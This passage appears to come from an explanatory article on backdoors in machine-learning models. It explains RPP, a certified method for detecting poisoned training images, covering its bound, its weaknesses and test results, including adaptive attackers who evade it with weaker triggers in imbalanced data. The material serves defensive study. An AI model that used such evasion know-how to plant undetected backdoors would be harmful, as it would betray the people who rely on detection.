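Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* also discusses a 2026 attack on Classic McEliece, an encryption system based on error-correcting codes. None of these backdoor results relies on that system.

The theorems assume only that the problems have no polynomial-time solution. An algorithm faster than exponential but slower than polynomial wouldn't contradict them, though attackers might need larger secret keys. A polynomial-time algorithm for lattice problems would help the defender, because it could expose the secret pattern in the random weights.

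### Certified detection

Some defences have a mathematical guarantee against a limited kind of attack. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers such a guarantee for finding poisoned pictures in a training set. The method trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each picture several times, and records the largest change in any class's probability each time. The picture's score is the average of these changes. A score is suspicious if it falls below a low percentile of the scores for a small clean set, because triggers tend to keep the prediction steady.

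According to their theorem, RPP is certain to detect a poisoned picture if its trigger δ satisfies

‖δ‖₂ ≥ σ[Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)].

Here ‖δ‖₂, the trigger's size, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and σ is the noise level. The model gives the attacker's label a probability of p on the triggered picture and at most p̄ on the clean picture with noise. The score is at most ζ, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.2 and p̄ = 0.3, ‖δ‖₂ must be at least 1.33. The theorem also assumes that noise lowers the probability of the attacker's label on a triggered picture.

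The guarantee appears weaker than it sounds because, in practice, Lin and colleagues use the detection threshold as their estimate of ζ. By definition, RPP detects any poisoned picture whose score is at most this threshold, whatever the size of the trigger. If a large trigger stops working when noise is added, the picture would have a high score and RPP would miss it. The defender can't rule this out without knowing which pictures are poisoned.

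The guarantee on false alarms is clearer. If the clean pictures under inspection have the same distribution of scores as the n pictures in the clean set, the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1). With α = 0.05 and n = 100, this limit is about 6%. In tests of the guarantee with these settings and patch triggers, RPP detected 84.5–100% of the poisoned pictures, but the false-alarm rate ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%. One possible reason for the high rates is that the preliminary model had trained on the inspected pictures but not on the clean set, which would make its predictions on the inspected pictures steadier.

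Detection was less reliable for some other triggers. In a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest, RPP found only 52.2% of the pictures with an invisible trigger that differs from picture to picture.

Lin and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the score worked. When these attackers put weaker triggers in more of the training pictures, RPP still detected 99.7% of the poisoned pictures in a balanced dataset, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

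RPP offers no guarantee for inputs that arrive after release. It inspects training data, which a customer with a finished network doesn't have, and it assumes that the attacker can't control training. A defender could calculate the same score for incoming pictures, since it depends only on the class probabilities, but would have to test its detection and false-alarm rates on their own classifier.
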